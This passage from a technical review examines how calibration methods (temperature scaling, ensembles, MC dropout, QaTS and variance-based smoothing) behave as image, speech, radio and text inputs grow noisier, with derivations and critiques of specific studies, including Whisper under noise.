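More recent results show that ensembles can also become badly calibrated. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, tested ensembles of four networks. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the ensemble's ECE stayed below 2% at every severity of ImageNet-C, while a single network's rose from 4.2% to 9.6%. But on CIFAR-100-C, ECE rose from 5.4% to 17.1% for an ensemble of the same type of network.

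### When scaling made things worse

Temperature scaling worsened calibration on the Criteo data. It raised the median ECE over the shifted test sets from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. Always predicting the average click rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.38.

Scaling raised the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829, probably because the fitted temperature was below 1. At an infinite temperature, each of the two classes has a probability of 0.5, so the NLL is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Because the loss is convex in $1/T$, a temperature above 1 can't give an NLL higher than the larger of 0.693 and the unscaled NLL. If both medians come from the same trained network, the increase to 0.829 therefore requires a temperature below 1. In that case, the network was slightly underconfident on clean data, and the fit sharpened its probabilities. This also lowered its entropy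 on the shifted data, where it was already overconfident. Hekler and colleagues later found a similar problem with EVA.

### Where the benchmark measured entropy

Most of the evidence on corrupted photographs consists of accuracy, ECE and Brier scores. Ovadia and colleagues reported entropy as histograms, mainly for foreign inputs and text, and did not plot mean entropy against corruption intensity. Denoodt and Oramas later plotted this for CIFAR-10 under Gaussian noise. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also uses the entropy of a 20-layer network to detect corruption in a stream of CIFAR-10-C images, after seeing at most 50 clean ones.

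The histograms show mixed results. Most networks trained on MNIST had very low entropy on Not-MNIST, a set of images that are not digits, so they were confident even though every possible answer was wrong. SVI had the highest entropy there. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on house numbers. In the text task, most methods had the highest entropy on sentences from an unrelated collection and lower entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroup topics. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on those topics than on familiar ones, and temperature scaling did not appear to raise entropy on the unfamiliar topics much.

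Confidence can fall even as ECE rises. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the means but add up in the ECE. Accuracy and ECE are therefore enough to put limits on mean confidence when a paper doesn't report it. For the single ViT-B/16 that Suteu and Şerban tested on ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 73.8% at severity 1 to 39.9% at severity 5, with ECEs of 4.2% and 9.6%. Its mean confidence must therefore have been at least 69.6% at severity 1 and at most 49.5% at severity 5, a fall of at least 20 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 34. Mean entropy very probably rose, but not by enough to keep the network calibrated.

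### High entropy with poor calibration

Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on house numbers but was often worse calibrated than ensembles and dropout on corrupted photographs. One reason for the difference is that the two results concern different images. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is correct for a house number, so there is no meaningful accuracy to compare with confidence. The histogram shows only how widely each method spread its probabilities.

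Temperature scaling an overconfident network also raises its entropy on both house numbers and ordinary photographs, without adding any information about which images are foreign. Detecting foreign images requires a clear difference in entropy between the two groups, which high entropy on one group does not guarantee.

High entropy and poor calibration can also occur on the same images. Suppose a network with ten classes is right about 30% of a set of noisy photographs, but always gives its top class a probability of 0.80 and divides the rest evenly. Its entropy is 0.94 nats, and its confidence is 50 percentage points too high. A temperature of 1.38 raises the entropy to 1.55 nats, about two thirds of the maximum, and lowers the confidence to 0.60, which is still 30 points too high.

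Suppose a second network, also with 30% accuracy, gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to three classes and zero to the others. Its entropy is 1.09 nats, and its confidence is 10 points too high. The second network is better calibrated despite its lower entropy, because ECE uses only the largest predicted probability, while entropy uses all of them. Ranking methods by entropy on noisy images can therefore give a different order from ranking them by ECE.

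### Temperatures that depend on the input

A fixed temperature is the same for a clear photograph and a noisy one. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, instead gave each image its own temperature, based on the network's confidence. Their method, QaTS, first finds the share $q$ of clean held-out images on which the network was no more confident than on the new image. It then sets

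$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q) + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that minimise the NLL on the clean held-out data. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, an image with $q = 0.9$ gets a temperature of 1.0, while one with $q = 0.1$ gets 2.6. As with a fixed temperature, the predicted class does not change.

They fitted both kinds of temperature on clean CIFAR-100 images and applied them unchanged to CIFAR-100-C. For ViT-B/16, the ECE in per cent, averaged over the 15 corruptions, was:

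| Severity | No scaling | Fixed temperature | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 10.79 | 9.43 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 19.00 | 16.79 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 26.69 | 23.64 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 9.89 |

QaTS did much better at every severity, but its ECE still more than quadrupled from clean images to severity 5. Noise was harder than most other corruptions. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the ECE was 55.5% without scaling, 48.7% with a fixed temperature and 18.7% with QaTS. Under zoom blur at the same severity, the figures were 18.2%, 16.0% and 3.3%.

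This robustness probably arises because QaTS amplifies the drop in confidence that noise causes. $q$ compares each new image with the clean held-out images, so if noise lowers the network's confidence on a photograph, $q$ falls and the temperature rises. This explanation is more plausible than that of Chakraborty and colleagues, who attribute the robustness to the use of ranks, which they expect to stay stable when corruption changes the scale of the logits.

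They measured ECE, not entropy, but the formula suggests that where noise lowers confidence, the higher temperature should make entropy rise more steeply than a fixed temperature would. If noise instead makes the network more confident, $q$ approaches 1 and the temperature falls towards its minimum, $b$. QaTS would then soften the confident mistakes least, making the entropy of those images even more misleading.

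The comparison probably also exaggerates the advantage over a fixed temperature, which did unusually little in this experiment. It reduced ECE by only 11% to 13% at every level, including on clean images, so corruption did not cause its weakness here. In an earlier paper, *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022), a fixed temperature more than halved the ECE of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100-C, from 24.3% to 11.8%. The paper's adaptive method, in which a small additional network predicts the temperature from the classifier's internal features, reached 11.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, the ECE was 18.5% without scaling, 12.7% with a fixed temperature and 10.9% with the adaptive method, but the last two differed by about as much as repeated runs of the adaptive method did.

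The two studies used different networks and different adaptive methods, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, QaTS's threefold advantage at severity 5 may not be typical of adaptive temperatures.

### Dialogue with missing and unfamiliar words

Temperature scaling performed better relative to ensembles in a study of text. In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*, Lee, Park and Choi (2021) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to pick the right reply to a conversation from ten candidates. They then replaced up to half of the words in each conversation with synonyms that did not occur in the training dialogues. In a second test, they deleted up to five of the six preceding turns.

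Replacing half of the words lowered accuracy from 0.895 to 0.441. ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.259 without scaling, from 0.009 to 0.156 with temperature scaling, from 0.023 to 0.233 with dropout, and from 0.018 to 0.183 with an ensemble. At every level of replacement and deletion, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, and the ensemble had the best accuracy and Brier score.

In these figures, confidence also fell as the text became harder to understand. If the unscaled model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70. With temperature scaling, it fell from about 0.90 to 0.60. The fixed temperature therefore made confidence fall more under the shift, although accuracy fell even further.

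Unfamiliar vocabulary was only part of the problem, because accuracy still fell to 0.505 and the unscaled ECE rose to 0.213 when Lee and colleagues used common words as replacements. They attribute this to bad substitutions that changed the meaning of the conversation. Results at different replacement levels are also not perfectly comparable, because the number of usable test examples fell from 6,609 at 20% replacement to 2,787 at 50%.

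Temperature scaling gave similar results on dialogue and on CIFAR-10, which also has ten possible answers. With 45% of the words replaced, the scaled model had a Brier score of 0.673 and an ECE of 0.132, against upper quartiles of 0.670 and 0.180 for the scaled CIFAR-10 network. The ensemble changed more, with an ECE of 0.152 on dialogue at this level against an upper quartile of 0.110 on CIFAR-10. So temperature scaling beat the ensemble on dialogue partly because the ensemble did worse there than on CIFAR-10.

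This may be because all five of Lee and colleagues' networks started from the same pretrained BERT and were trained for only one more pass through the dialogue data, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained their image networks separately from random starting weights. Networks with so much in common may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text, so averaging them would do little to lower confidence. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. The number of networks probably does not explain the result, since they used five instead of ten, and five had already given most of the benefit on photographs. Dropout had a further disadvantage because they averaged only five predictions per input, compared with 128 in the image experiments.

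## Speakers, radio transmitters and small images under rising noise

Denoodt and Oramas plotted mean entropy and accuracy against noise intensity for three tasks: recognising speakers, identifying the device that sent a radio signal, and classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of the input, and trained each network ten times with different random seeds.

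### Three tasks and four methods

The speech data are a 100-hour subset of LibriSpeech with 251 speakers. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) used the same recordings in *Greedy InfoMax for Biologically Plausible Self-Supervised Representation Learning* to test a method for training a network one module at a time. For comparison, they trained an ordinary supervised network, which identified the speaker correctly in 98.5% of clean clips. Denoodt and Oramas adapted that network by removing a recurrent layer and adding batch normalisation, which keeps the activations on a steady scale during training, so the adapted network's accuracy on clean speech may differ. They had 22,830 examples for training, 2,854 for validation and 2,854 for testing, or about 11 test clips per speaker.

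The adapted network computes logits at 128 positions in the clip, 10 milliseconds apart, and averages them to get the logits for the whole clip. The filter sizes imply that each position depends on only about 29 milliseconds of sound.

The radio task has 20 transmitters and more data, with 70,000 training, 9,900 validation and 20,100 test signals. Denoodt and Oramas cut off the first 500 time steps of each signal to make its parts more alike, leaving 1,580 steps with two values each. For CIFAR-10, they used a small image network that computes logits on an 8 × 8 grid and averages them in the same way.

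The experiments compared a plain network, temperature scaling and MC dropout with the proposed method, variance-based smoothing, which computes a new temperature for each input. Temperature scaling and smoothing both reuse the plain network's weights. MC dropout uses a separately trained network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 after every hidden layer, and averages ten passes per input.

To fit $T$, they froze the weights, started from $T = 1$ and minimised the cross-entropy on the validation set for ten epochs, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. This took about 450 steps on the speech data. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so $T$ could have reached about 5, and an unfinished fit is unlikely to explain the results. The validation data contained no added noise.

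### How strong the noise was

For speech and radio, Denoodt and Oramas used Gaussian noise and speckle noise. Gaussian noise is the hiss $x + \lambda\varepsilon$ described earlier. Speckle noise multiplies each random number by the signal's own value before adding it:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = x + \lambda\,(x \odot \varepsilon)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-wise multiplication, so the noise is louder where the signal is louder, and silent parts stay silent. For both kinds of noise, $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, but the same $\lambda$ can produce very different amounts of noise.

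Let $P$ be the average power of the signal, the mean of $x^2$. The numbers in $\varepsilon$ are independent of the signal and have a variance of 1, so the speckle noise has an expected power of $\lambda^2 P$. The signal's power cancels in the ratio:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{speckle}} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P}{\lambda^2 P} = -20\log_{10}\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 0.6$ this is 4.4 dB, for a whisper or a shout. Gaussian noise has a power of $\lambda^2$ whatever the signal, so $P$ remains in the formula:

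$$\text{SNR}_{\text{Gaussian}} = 10\log_{10}P - 20\log_{10}\lambda$$

A recording that is 20 dB quieter than another has a 20 dB lower SNR at the same $\lambda$. Each point on a Gaussian entropy curve therefore averages over clips with different SNRs.

Telephone engineers have long tested speech coders with speckle noise, which they call modulated noise. It imitates the rounding errors of digital telephony, which grow with the signal. ITU (2019), a software manual from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the noisy signal (apart from some filtering) as $x + 10^{-Q/20}\,x\,n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and shows that $Q$ is the SNR in decibels. This is the formula above with $\lambda = 10^{-Q/20}$. MathWorks' *mnru*, a function for the same test, has typical settings of 5, 15, 25 and 35 dB, equivalent to $\lambda$ = 0.56, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02. More than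 two fifths of the speckle range that Denoodt and Oramas used is noisier than the noisiest of these settings.

For Gaussian noise, a conversion needs a level for the speech. The same function's documentation gives a recommended reference level of 26.15 dB below the digital overload point. If waveforms are on the usual scale from −1 to 1, this is a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of about 0.049. The LibriSpeech clips vary in loudness, so the last column below is only an illustration:

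| $\lambda$ | Speckle noise, SNR in dB at any loudness | Gaussian noise, SNR in dB at the reference level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.0 | 13.9 |
| 0.05 | 26.0 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | −6.2 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | −15.7 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | −21.7 |
| 1 | 0.0 | −26.2 |

At this level, Gaussian noise has about 400 times the power of speckle noise with the same $\lambda$. Gaussian noise is already as strong as the speech at $\lambda = 0.05$ and is stronger over about 95% of the horizontal axis. Speckle noise matches the speech only at the end of its range. A failure at $\lambda = 0.6$ therefore matters more in practice under speckle noise than under Gaussian noise, which may leave hardly any information about the speaker.

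Setting the SNR directly avoids the problem. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark for searching text with spoken questions, multiplies each noise recording by

$$\alpha_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{RMS}(x)}{\text{RMS}(d)}\,10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$$

where $d$ is the noise, so that quiet and loud questions get the same SNR. Even then, the frequencies of the noise matter. Both noises in the speaker task have equal power at all frequencies, whereas speech is weaker at high ones. ITU (2023), the summary of the current standard for modulated noise, notes that its new version for fullband audio shapes the noise like average speech because this makes the degradation more representative.

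On CIFAR-10, Denoodt and Oramas used Gaussian noise and two geometric changes, for which an SNR has little meaning. The affine transformation rotates an image by up to 30 degrees, shears it and scales it by a factor of $1 + \lambda$. The elastic distortion randomly moves each pixel of the 32-pixel-wide images by up to 5 pixels horizontally and vertically.

### The entropy curves

In all three tasks, the plain network's entropy rose at first, but at high noise intensities the network was confident and wrong. Temperature scaling did not prevent this, and the scaled network has the same accuracy curve as the plain one.

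For speech under speckle noise, the plain network's entropy flattened at about $\lambda = 0.6$. Between there and $\lambda = 1$, the SNR falls from 4.4 to 0 dB, so the noise power nearly triples, but entropy hardly rises. To a user who sees only the output, clips at 4 dB and at 0 dB look about equally uncertain on average.

Denoodt and Oramas measured the calibration of their single networks only on clean inputs. Still, entropy and accuracy together can prove that a network is overconfident. No class has a higher probability than the top one, so every $-\ln p_k$ is at least $-\ln p_{\max}$. Entropy is a weighted average of these terms, which gives

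$$H \ge -\ln p_{\max}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max} \ge e^{-H}$$

Because $e^{-H}$ is a convex function, the mean confidence over a test set is also at least $e^{-\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the mean entropy. If accuracy is below $e^{-\bar H}$, the network is overconfident on average. With an accuracy of 10%, for example, any mean entropy below 2.30 nats is too low. If noise has reduced a 251-speaker network to chance, any mean entropy below the maximum of 5.53 nats is too low. An entropy curve that levels off below the maximum while accuracy falls towards chance must therefore end in overconfidence, even though the entropy itself never falls. (A higher mean entropy does not prove good calibration, because the inequality only works in one direction.)

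Fitting $T$ improved calibration on clean speech and radio signals. When the plain radio network's confidence was between 80% and 90%, it was right only about 65% of the time, and temperature scaling brought its confidence much closer to its accuracy. In the speaker task, temperature scaling was the best calibrated of the four methods, although results varied a lot between runs. Since the plain networks were overconfident in both tasks, the fitted temperatures must have been mostly above 1, which raises predictive entropy, but the increase was not enough to prevent overconfidence at high noise.

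On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling sharpened the probabilities and made calibration on clean test images worse, which is odd because the plain network was already overconfident on those images. For the fit to sharpen the probabilities, the NLL on the validation data must have been lower than the mean entropy there. The validation images may therefore have been easier for the network than the test images, perhaps because it had already seen them in training. Denoodt and Oramas do not give a cause. The sharpening must also have made the network look more certain on noisy images, adding to the overconfidence that temperature scaling is supposed to reduce.

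MC dropout did best on speech. Its entropy also followed the loss of accuracy well on radio signals, under both kinds of noise. On CIFAR-10, its entropy dropped at higher noise intensities and varied widely between runs, and some runs seemed more confident on noisy images than on clean ones. It was generally underconfident on clean inputs, so part of its high entropy under noise was present before any noise was added. Its weights and accuracy also differ from the plain network's, which makes the entropy curves harder to compare, because a method that loses accuracy sooner ought to have higher entropy sooner.

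### A temperature set by disagreement

Denoodt and Oramas looked for a remedy that needs less computation, for tasks where part of the input is enough for a reasonable guess. Half a second of speech often identifies the speaker, and a short stretch of a radio signal can identify the transmitter. If a network gives different answers for different parts of one clip, its answer for the whole clip deserves less confidence.

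The simplest approach is to classify each part separately and average the probabilities, as in an ensemble. They found that this made the outputs too uncertain on both clean and unfamiliar data. It also reduced accuracy, because each prediction had less context. A silent half-second contains no information about the speaker, but the softmax still assigns it probabilities that add up to 1, and these count as much in the average as those from a clear part.

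Variance-based smoothing keeps the network's usual logits for the whole input and uses the parts only to set the temperature:

1. The network computes logits at each position, as it already does before its final averaging step.
2. A moving average over neighbouring positions gives each part more context. For speech, the method averages 40 positions at a time, so one part covers about 0.4 seconds and there are 89 overlapping parts. For radio signals, it averages 10 of 79 positions and gets 70 parts. For images, it uses the 64 positions as they are.
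3. For each class $k$, the method computes the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that class's logit over the $J$ parts.
4. It averages these over the $K$ classes to get a single measure of disagreement, $\bar\sigma$.
5. It turns the disagreement into a temperature, divides the usual logits by it and applies the softmax.

In symbols, with $z_{jk}$ as the logit of class $k$ in part $j$ and $\mu_k$ as its mean over the parts,

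$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(z_{jk}-\mu_k)^2}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k$$

$$T(x) = \max\bigl(\alpha(\bar\sigma + \beta),\,1\bigr)$$

The number $\beta$, which is normally negative, sets the amount of disagreement at which softening begins, and $\alpha$ controls how fast the temperature rises after that. The maximum keeps the temperature at or above 1, so the method never makes an output more certain.

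Suppose a network chooses between three speakers, and the logits are 12, 0 and 0 in the first half of a clip and 0, 8 and 0 in the second. The average logits are 6, 4 and 0, which give an entropy of 0.38 nats. A second clip has logits of 6, 4 and 0 in both halves. The plain network gives the two clips the same probabilities, and they remain identical to each other under any fixed temperature. But the standard deviations of the logits across the two halves are 8.5, 5.7 and 0 in the first clip, which average to 4.7, and all zero in the second. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -3$, the first clip gets a temperature of 1.7 and an entropy of 0.64 nats, while the second stays at 0.38. With $\alpha = 5$, the first clip's temperature is 8.6 and its entropy is 1.06 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10.

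The method thus uses information that the final logits do not contain. Its parts can disagree widely even when the averaged output has high confidence, so it can strongly soften confident mistakes, which the adaptive method QaTS softens least.

For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, smoothing needed 0.35 GB of memory, the same as the plain network, compared with 3.34 GB for an ensemble of ten networks and 4.04 GB for MC dropout with its ten passes run in parallel. The ensemble and MC dropout also need ten times as much computation as the plain network, whereas smoothing adds only the standard deviations to the plain network's computation.

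### Where disagreement followed the noise

On radio signals, $\bar\sigma$ rose steadily with both kinds of noise, at a different rate for each, in line with the fall in accuracy. The smoothed network's entropy then followed accuracy about as well as MC dropout's. In the speaker task, the smoothed network's entropy kept rising under speckle noise after the plain network's had flattened. The smoothed network also improved on the plain one under Gaussian noise, mainly at high intensities, but MC dropout was still better on that task.

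On photographs, disagreement between positions in the CIFAR-10 network grew in proportion to the loss of accuracy under Gaussian noise and elastic distortion, and the smoothed entropy did better than MC dropout's. This was surprising because a corner of a photograph rarely shows what the whole photograph contains, and single positions were right only about 27% of the time. The parts apparently don't need to be good classifiers for their disagreement to be informative. It may be enough that noise disturbs them in different ways.

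### Where it did not

Under affine transformations, by contrast, disagreement fell along with accuracy as images became more rotated, sheared and rescaled. Denoodt and Oramas conclude that the parts must differ enough from each other for their variance to be informative. Because the temperature could not go below 1, falling disagreement could not sharpen the probabilities, and the smoothed entropy stayed close to the plain network's. The method therefore offered no improvement for this corruption, the only one that moved the whole image together.

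In the speaker task, disagreement fell when a little Gaussian noise was added and recovered only as the noise grew. Denoodt and Oramas could not explain this dip. They first suspected the large number of classes, because the logits of unlikely speakers can vary widely with almost no effect on the probabilities. For example, if the first class is correct, the logits (17, 0.05, 0.01, −0.05) and (17, −20, −20, −20) both give a cross-entropy of practically zero, so training barely favours one set over the other. But a network trained on only ten speakers showed the same dip. Changing the length of the parts and keeping only long recordings did not remove it either.

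Pauses in speech might cause the dip. In a clean clip, the parts that are mostly voice may have quite different logits from the parts that are mostly silence. Faint hiss fills the silences and could make the parts more alike before it obscures the voice. Speckle noise doesn't fill the silences, and it produced no dip. This explanation is speculative, but it could be tested on clips without pauses.

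The formula for $\bar\sigma$ has another weakness that applies to every task. Adding the same amount to all the logits for one part of a clip changes the standard deviations but not the softmax probabilities. If one half of a clip has the logits 2 and 0 and the other half has 12 and 10, both halves give the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. Yet each class has a standard deviation of 7.1, which indicates strong disagreement between two identical predictions. Subtracting the mean logit from each part before computing the standard deviations would fix this. The average over classes also gives a speaker with a probability of one in a billion the same weight as the two leading candidates. With 251 speakers, most of $\bar\sigma$ comes from classes that have almost no influence on the output.

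On clean speech, the smoothed network gave very low confidence to many correct predictions. The settings help explain this. For speech, $\beta$ was minus the 95th percentile of $\bar\sigma$ on the validation set, and $\alpha$ was 5. The temperature rises above 1 only when $\bar\sigma$ exceeds that percentile by more than 0.2, so fewer than 5% of clean clips should be affected, or about 140 of the 2,854 test clips. But a clip one unit above the percentile gets a temperature of 5, and a clip two units above gets 10, which with 251 speakers can push confidence down to a few per cent. The network often had the right answer for these clips. A cough, a pause or a change of tone can cause disagreement between the parts of a clean recording without necessarily preventing the network from recognising the voice.

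### The choice of settings

Denoodt and Oramas describe $\beta$ inconsistently. When they introduce the method, they recommend values between minus the 50th and minus the 95th percentile of $\bar\sigma$ on the validation set, so that softening begins only beyond a threshold. The speech setting follows this advice, but for radio signals and CIFAR-10 they give $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \text{Avg}(\bar\sigma) + 0.5$, which is positive.

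The sign of $\beta$ makes a large difference because only a negative $\beta$ creates a threshold. Suppose $\bar\sigma$ averages 2 on clean inputs and is 5 for one noisy input. With the printed formula, $\beta$ is 2.5, so an average clean input gets a temperature of 4.5 and the noisy one gets 7.5. If the intended value was $-(\text{Avg}(\bar\sigma) + 0.5)$, the temperatures are 1 and 2.5. If it was $-\text{Avg}(\bar\sigma) + 0.5$, they are 1 and 3.5.

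The results on transformed images also suggest that the printed formula is missing a minus sign. The smoothed entropy on those images resembled the plain network's, which requires temperatures near 1. A positive $\beta$ would normally keep temperatures well above 1, even as disagreement fell. Good calibration on clean images also suggests a missing sign, because a temperature of 4.5 on every clean input would probably make a network severely underconfident. But neither observation shows which negative value the experiment used, and anyone who repeats it from the printed formula may get quite different curves.

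Denoodt and Oramas tuned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each dataset by "balancing entropy levels across different noise levels" while keeping calibration reliable, whereas temperature scaling's only parameter came from clean validation data and MC dropout ran at a fixed rate of one half. The smoothed networks therefore had an advantage on entropy, the quantity plotted. For photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied separate corruptions for tuning to avoid this problem. Unless Denoodt and Oramas tuned and tested on different kinds of noise, their entropy curves overstate how well the method would do on an unfamiliar kind.

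It is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from tuning. A fixed temperature chosen using noisy data would probably have been higher, which would have raised the entropy of noisy inputs but made the model underconfident on clean ones. It still could not have distinguished two clips with the same logits, as the example with three speakers shows. Tuning two numbers also cannot help when disagreement contains no signal, which is why the method failed on affine transformations.

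The curves of $\bar\sigma$ are better evidence than the entropy curves because they do not depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$. $\bar\sigma$ rises steadily with noise for radio signals, for speech under speckle noise, and for photographs under Gaussian noise and elastic distortion, so disagreement between parts carries information about noise in these cases. The claim that smoothing matches or beats MC dropout is weaker because it depends on the tuned settings.

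### Ten networks and 251 speakers

Disagreement can also come from separate networks instead of separate parts. Denoodt and Oramas combined their ten speaker networks, trained from different seeds, into a deep ensemble and tested it under Gaussian noise. They then built a smoothed version that averages the ten networks' logits, computes $\bar\sigma$ from the differences between the networks, and divides the average logits by the resulting temperature. For this version, they set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to minus the 75th percentile.

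They measured how far each output was from a uniform guess by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the divergence of an output from the uniform distribution, the formula reduces to

$$D = \ln K - H$$

so it contains the same information as entropy. It is zero for a uniform guess and 5.53 for complete certainty about one of 251 speakers. As noise increased, the divergence of the smoothed ensemble fell smoothly to zero. That of the ordinary ensemble stopped falling near 3.5, which corresponds to an entropy of about 2.03 nats, or between seven and eight equally likely speakers.

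The number of networks explains where the divergence stopped falling. If each of the ten networks is certain of one speaker, the ensemble's average is most even when they all predict different speakers. Each of those speakers then has a probability of 0.1, so the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and the divergence cannot fall below 5.53 − 2.30 = 3.22. If two pairs of networks agree and the other six all predict different speakers, the entropy is 2.03 nats and the divergence is 3.50, as in the experiment. The predictions will not have split this way on every noisy clip, but the plateau is about where it should be for ten nearly certain networks with some agreement.

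Networks that are less than certain can go further. Let $p_m$ be the output of network $m$ and $\bar p$ the average over $M$ networks. For every class, the average is at least $1/M$ times the probability from any one network, so $-\ln \bar p_k \le \ln M - \ln p_{mk}$. Multiplying by $p_{mk}$, adding up the classes and averaging over the networks gives

$$H(\bar p) \le \ln M + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

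The entropy of an ensemble of $M$ networks can exceed the average entropy of its members by at most $\ln M$. Ten networks can therefore reach a uniform guess over 251 speakers only if their average entropy is at least 3.22 nats. Doubling the number of networks raises the limit by only 0.69 nats, and an ensemble of completely certain networks would need 251 members to reach a uniform guess.

Denoodt and Oramas attribute the plateau to small ensembles' lack of expressiveness when there are many classes. This explanation holds only if the members are confident, because ten uniform outputs average to a uniform output. The ensemble's entropy stalled because its members remained nearly certain in heavy noise but predicted different speakers. The same limit of $\ln 10$ applies to MC dropout with ten passes, which nevertheless did best among the single networks on speech. In tasks with ten classes,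 such as CIFAR-10, the limit has no effect because ten certain predictions can in principle produce the maximum entropy.

The smoothed ensemble does not have this limit, because it averages the logits and then applies the softmax once. It therefore differs from the ordinary ensemble in both what it averages and its temperature, and the temperature may be the less important difference. Suppose each of ten networks has a logit of 10 for a different speaker and 0 for the other 250, so each network is 98.9% certain. Averaging their probabilities gives an entropy of 2.40 nats. Averaging their logits gives ten speakers a logit of 1 and the rest a logit of 0, so the entropy after the softmax is 5.49 nats, almost the maximum, before any temperature scaling. An ensemble that averages logits at $T = 1$ would have shown how much the variance-based temperature adds.

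On clean speech, the ordinary ensemble had the lower ECE because its confident predictions were mostly right. Above about $\lambda = 0.05$, the smoothed ensemble had a much lower ECE, which was close to zero at high noise intensities. For speech at the reference level, the noise becomes as strong as the voice at about this value of $\lambda$.

An ECE near zero is easy to achieve when accuracy is near chance, because a uniform guess has it automatically. A uniform guess is still the right output if the clip no longer contains usable information about the speaker. In an example at $\lambda = 0.7$, the ordinary ensemble gave most of the probability to a few speakers and none to the correct one, while the smoothed ensemble's output was nearly uniform and gave the correct speaker some probability. The smoothed ensemble also generally had a lower Brier score under noise, so its advantage was not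 just due to how ECE works. All ten networks went into a single ensemble, so these results lack the repeated runs that support the comparisons between single networks.

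## Whisper speech recognition in noise

A speech recogniser outputs a set of probabilities for every token of its transcript, whereas a network that identifies speakers outputs one set for a whole clip. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) studied how noise affects the confidence of Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*. Whisper assigns probabilities to 51,865 tokens at each step, so its maximum entropy per step is 10.86 nats.

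They tested Whisper-medium-en, the medium-sized English model, on 400 sentences from R-SPIN, a hearing test. To make the noise, they filtered white noise to match the average spectrum of 500 utterances, then varied its loudness to follow the average envelope of 500 others. The result has the frequencies and rhythm of speech but no words. They mixed this noise with each sentence at 29 signal-to-noise ratios, from +10 dB down to −18 dB, where the noise has 63 times the power of the speech.

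The analysis excluded transcripts that Whisper had obviously made up, identified by signs such as a low average log-probability. Because this filter removes low-confidence transcripts, the remaining ones may overstate Whisper's overall confidence in heavy noise.

### Measuring errors and confidence

Word error rate (WER) is the number of words a recogniser replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser replaces one word of a six-word sentence and leaves out another, the WER is 2/6, or 33%. WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

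Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) measures how much the confidence scores reveal about which tokens are right. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of token $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the token is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The cross-entropy of the scores over $N$ tokens is

$$H_{\text{cond}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

$H_{\text{base}}$ is the same quantity when every token gets the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy. Then

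$$\text{NCE} = \frac{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{cond}}}{H_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose 80% of tokens are correct, which makes $H_{\text{base}}$ 0.50 nats. If the correct tokens have a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4, the NCE is 0.63. If every token has a confidence of 0.95, the NCE is −0.28, which is worse than giving every token a confidence of 0.8, the average accuracy.

Huo and colleagues also measured the share of all tokens that were overconfident errors, which they define as wrong tokens with a confidence of at least 0.7. This share does not measure calibration alone, because even a perfectly calibrated recogniser is wrong on 20% of the tokens to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and all of those count as overconfident errors.

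### Accuracy failed before calibration did

Word errors rose rapidly below 0 dB, but calibration changed little down to −5 dB. The ECE was 0.041 between 5 and 10 dB, 0.036 between 0 and 5 dB, and 0.038 between −5 and 0 dB. Calibration started to deteriorate sharply between −5 and −10 dB, and the ECE reached 0.240 in the noisiest band, from −18 to −15 dB. The NCE was highest between −5 and 0 dB, at 0.224, and fell to −0.893 in the noisiest band. Overconfident errors rose from 5.0% of tokens to 22.4%.

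Mean confidence and token accuracy cannot differ by more than the ECE, so they were within about 4 percentage points of each other in every band above −5 dB. As noise lowered accuracy, Whisper's mean confidence must have fallen almost as much, and its entropy very probably rose.

In the noisiest band, the gap may have been as large as 24 points. Huo and colleagues measured confidence but did not plot mean entropy against SNR, so their results do not show whether Whisper's entropy keeps rising in that band, levels off or falls.

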